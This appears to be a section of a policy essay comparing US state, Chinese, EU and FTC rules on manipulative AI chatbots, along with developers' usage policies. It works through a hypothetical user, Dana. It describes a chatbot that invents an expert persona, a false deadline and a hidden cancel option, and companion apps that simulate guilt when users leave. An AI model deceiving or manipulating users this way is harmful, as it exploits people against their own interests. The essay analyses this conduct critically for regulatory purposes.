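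No general federal law in the United States limits how many offers a company may make. California has a sensible rule for subscriptions. A company may show a customer an offer, such as a cheaper plan, while she is cancelling online, but it must display a button beside the offer that lets her finish cancelling.

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Washington State's 2026 companion law goes further and bans "manipulative engagement techniques", including simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when someone tries to end the conversation, as several of the apps in the audit of 1,200 goodbyes did. The ban protects only minors and takes effect in January 2027. In Virginia, two bills on companion chatbots and minors failed and went to the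 state's technology commission for study, its chief policy analyst told Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*.

China has the most direct rules on letting users leave. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft required emotional companions to provide an easy way to leave and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to do so. If a user asked to leave with a button or a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. Unlike Washington's ban, this protected adults too, and it applied whether or not a plea to stay was manipulative. Read strictly, it would rule out even a friendly "Already?", though that seems a small loss. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

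### Dana's case under two rules

Suppose Dana lives in Dublin, gives in to the half-price offer and pays €60 over the next year for an app she had wanted to leave. The company has put an AI system into service, and the false career and deadline are deceptive techniques. They also seem to have changed her decision. But €60 is probably not significant harm, so her case alone would likely fail under Article 5(1)(a).

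The article also covers harm to a group. If the same chatbot held 200,000 customers in this way, they would lose €12 million between them. A regulator could argue that this harm is significant, and the company would answer that each person lost only a small amount. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* have a separate section on significant harm, but only a court can settle a dispute like this.

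If Dana lived in Ohio, the FTC could apply its deception test to the same evening:

| What the chatbot did | Under Article 5(1)(a) | Under the FTC's deception test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented Claire's career | A deceptive technique | Deceptive if it would matter to a reasonable customer |
| Invented the midnight deadline | A deceptive technique | Deceptive |
| Hid the cancel command | Arguably manipulative | Deceptive if the buttons suggest there is no way to cancel |
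| Offered a free month and mentioned March | Arguably manipulative | Probably not deceptive |
| Likely result | No violation unless the harm is significant | A violation, based on the career and the deadline |

The FTC would not need to show that Dana lost a particular sum or that anyone at the company wanted to trick her. So the general law from the last century covers what happened to her that evening better than the AI Act does, except for the pressure after she refused. The AI Act's penalties are much larger, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and it makes some sense to reserve those for serious cases.

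### What the developers' own rules forbid

The budgeting company probably pays to use a larger developer's language model and accepts that developer's rules. These rules can be stricter than the law because a practice can break them without causing harm.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from using its services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to "exploit people's vulnerabilities". Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also forbids a model from steering users toward the model's own agenda, and gives psychological manipulation as an example. This rule doesn't cover Dana's chat, where the agenda belongs to the budgeting company, not the model.

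Anthropic addresses that gap more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. A company that builds on Claude may restrict it and give it a persona, but may not turn it against the users it serves. The constitution forbids manipulating users against their interests and gives "false urgency" and "exploiting emotions" as examples. Claude also must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when playing a character. An instruction to invent Dana's deadline would break these rules whether or not she renewed.

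Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is the most specific about fake experts. It forbids "misleading claims of expertise" in sensitive areas, including finance, when the purpose is to deceive, so it fits Claire better than California's law on healthcare licences. Google also treats harmful manipulation as a risk to monitor in its most capable models, but that part of its policy concerns large-scale changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and selling one subscription falls far short of that.

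All three sets of rules at least partly cover fake personas and the exploitation of weakness, but they barely address page design or how many offers may follow a refusal. This gap is understandable, since a developer can't easily see the buttons that a customer puts under a model's reply. Still, it leaves half of Dana's trouble outside the rules most likely to apply to her chatbot.

Published rules are also weak evidence of how models behave, as the experiments on AI disclosure and predatory lenders showed. But they have some legal force in the United States, because a company's public promise that its chatbot won't manipulate users may be deceptive if the company knows that the chatbot does.

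### The dispute over regulation

Critics worry that the new laws ban things legislators can't define. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects to "nebulous definitions" of harm and to the idea that chatbots are addictive. She counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns that differing state laws would burden companies and do little to protect children. She supports some regulation, and wants clear definitions with exceptions, better parental controls, and standards for AI that offers licensed professional services. Those standards might stop some chatbots from posing as experts.

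The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, since philosophers have argued for decades about what manipulation is without agreeing. A small company can't easily know whether a warm goodbye is a "manipulative engagement technique", and a cautious one might make its chatbot cold to everybody. But the complaint is much weaker against a ban on false deadlines, because anyone can understand that rule and an honest company loses nothing by following it.

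Others think the laws permit too much. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots and customer-service assistants have minimal duties under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that consumer law often already forbids dark patterns, but that making regulators prove unfairness through complex legal assessments hasn't stopped the patterns from spreading. She therefore welcomes the blacklist and wants the Commission to be equally firm about addictive features.

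The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, defended the decision, saying many adults like features such as streaks, which count the days in a row that someone has exercised or practised a language. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects the off switch to become another "stupid cookie banner" (quoted in Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Among people who told the Commission they wanted action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred to opt in. The figure doesn't show what most users want, because this group already saw a problem.

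Virkkunen's argument works for a streak in a language-learning app, which people can see and may have chosen, but not for a chatbot that pleads with people as they leave, because hardly anyone would switch that on. The sensible default probably depends on the feature.

A chatbot can write a trick that is not on any blacklist. The Commission's power to add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law should help. Sibony and colleagues want that power to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside the digital world. The general ban in Article 10 would still apply to tricks too new to be listed, though it would be somewhat vague.

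The German researchers quoted by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, welcome the proposal but say authorities have to enforce it consistently. That will be harder with chatbots than with websites, since the evidence is in private conversations that only the company can read in bulk. Regulators can demand some of this evidence. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The FTC issued these orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but it could use the same kind of order to ask a company what its chatbot does after a customer says no and asks to cancel.
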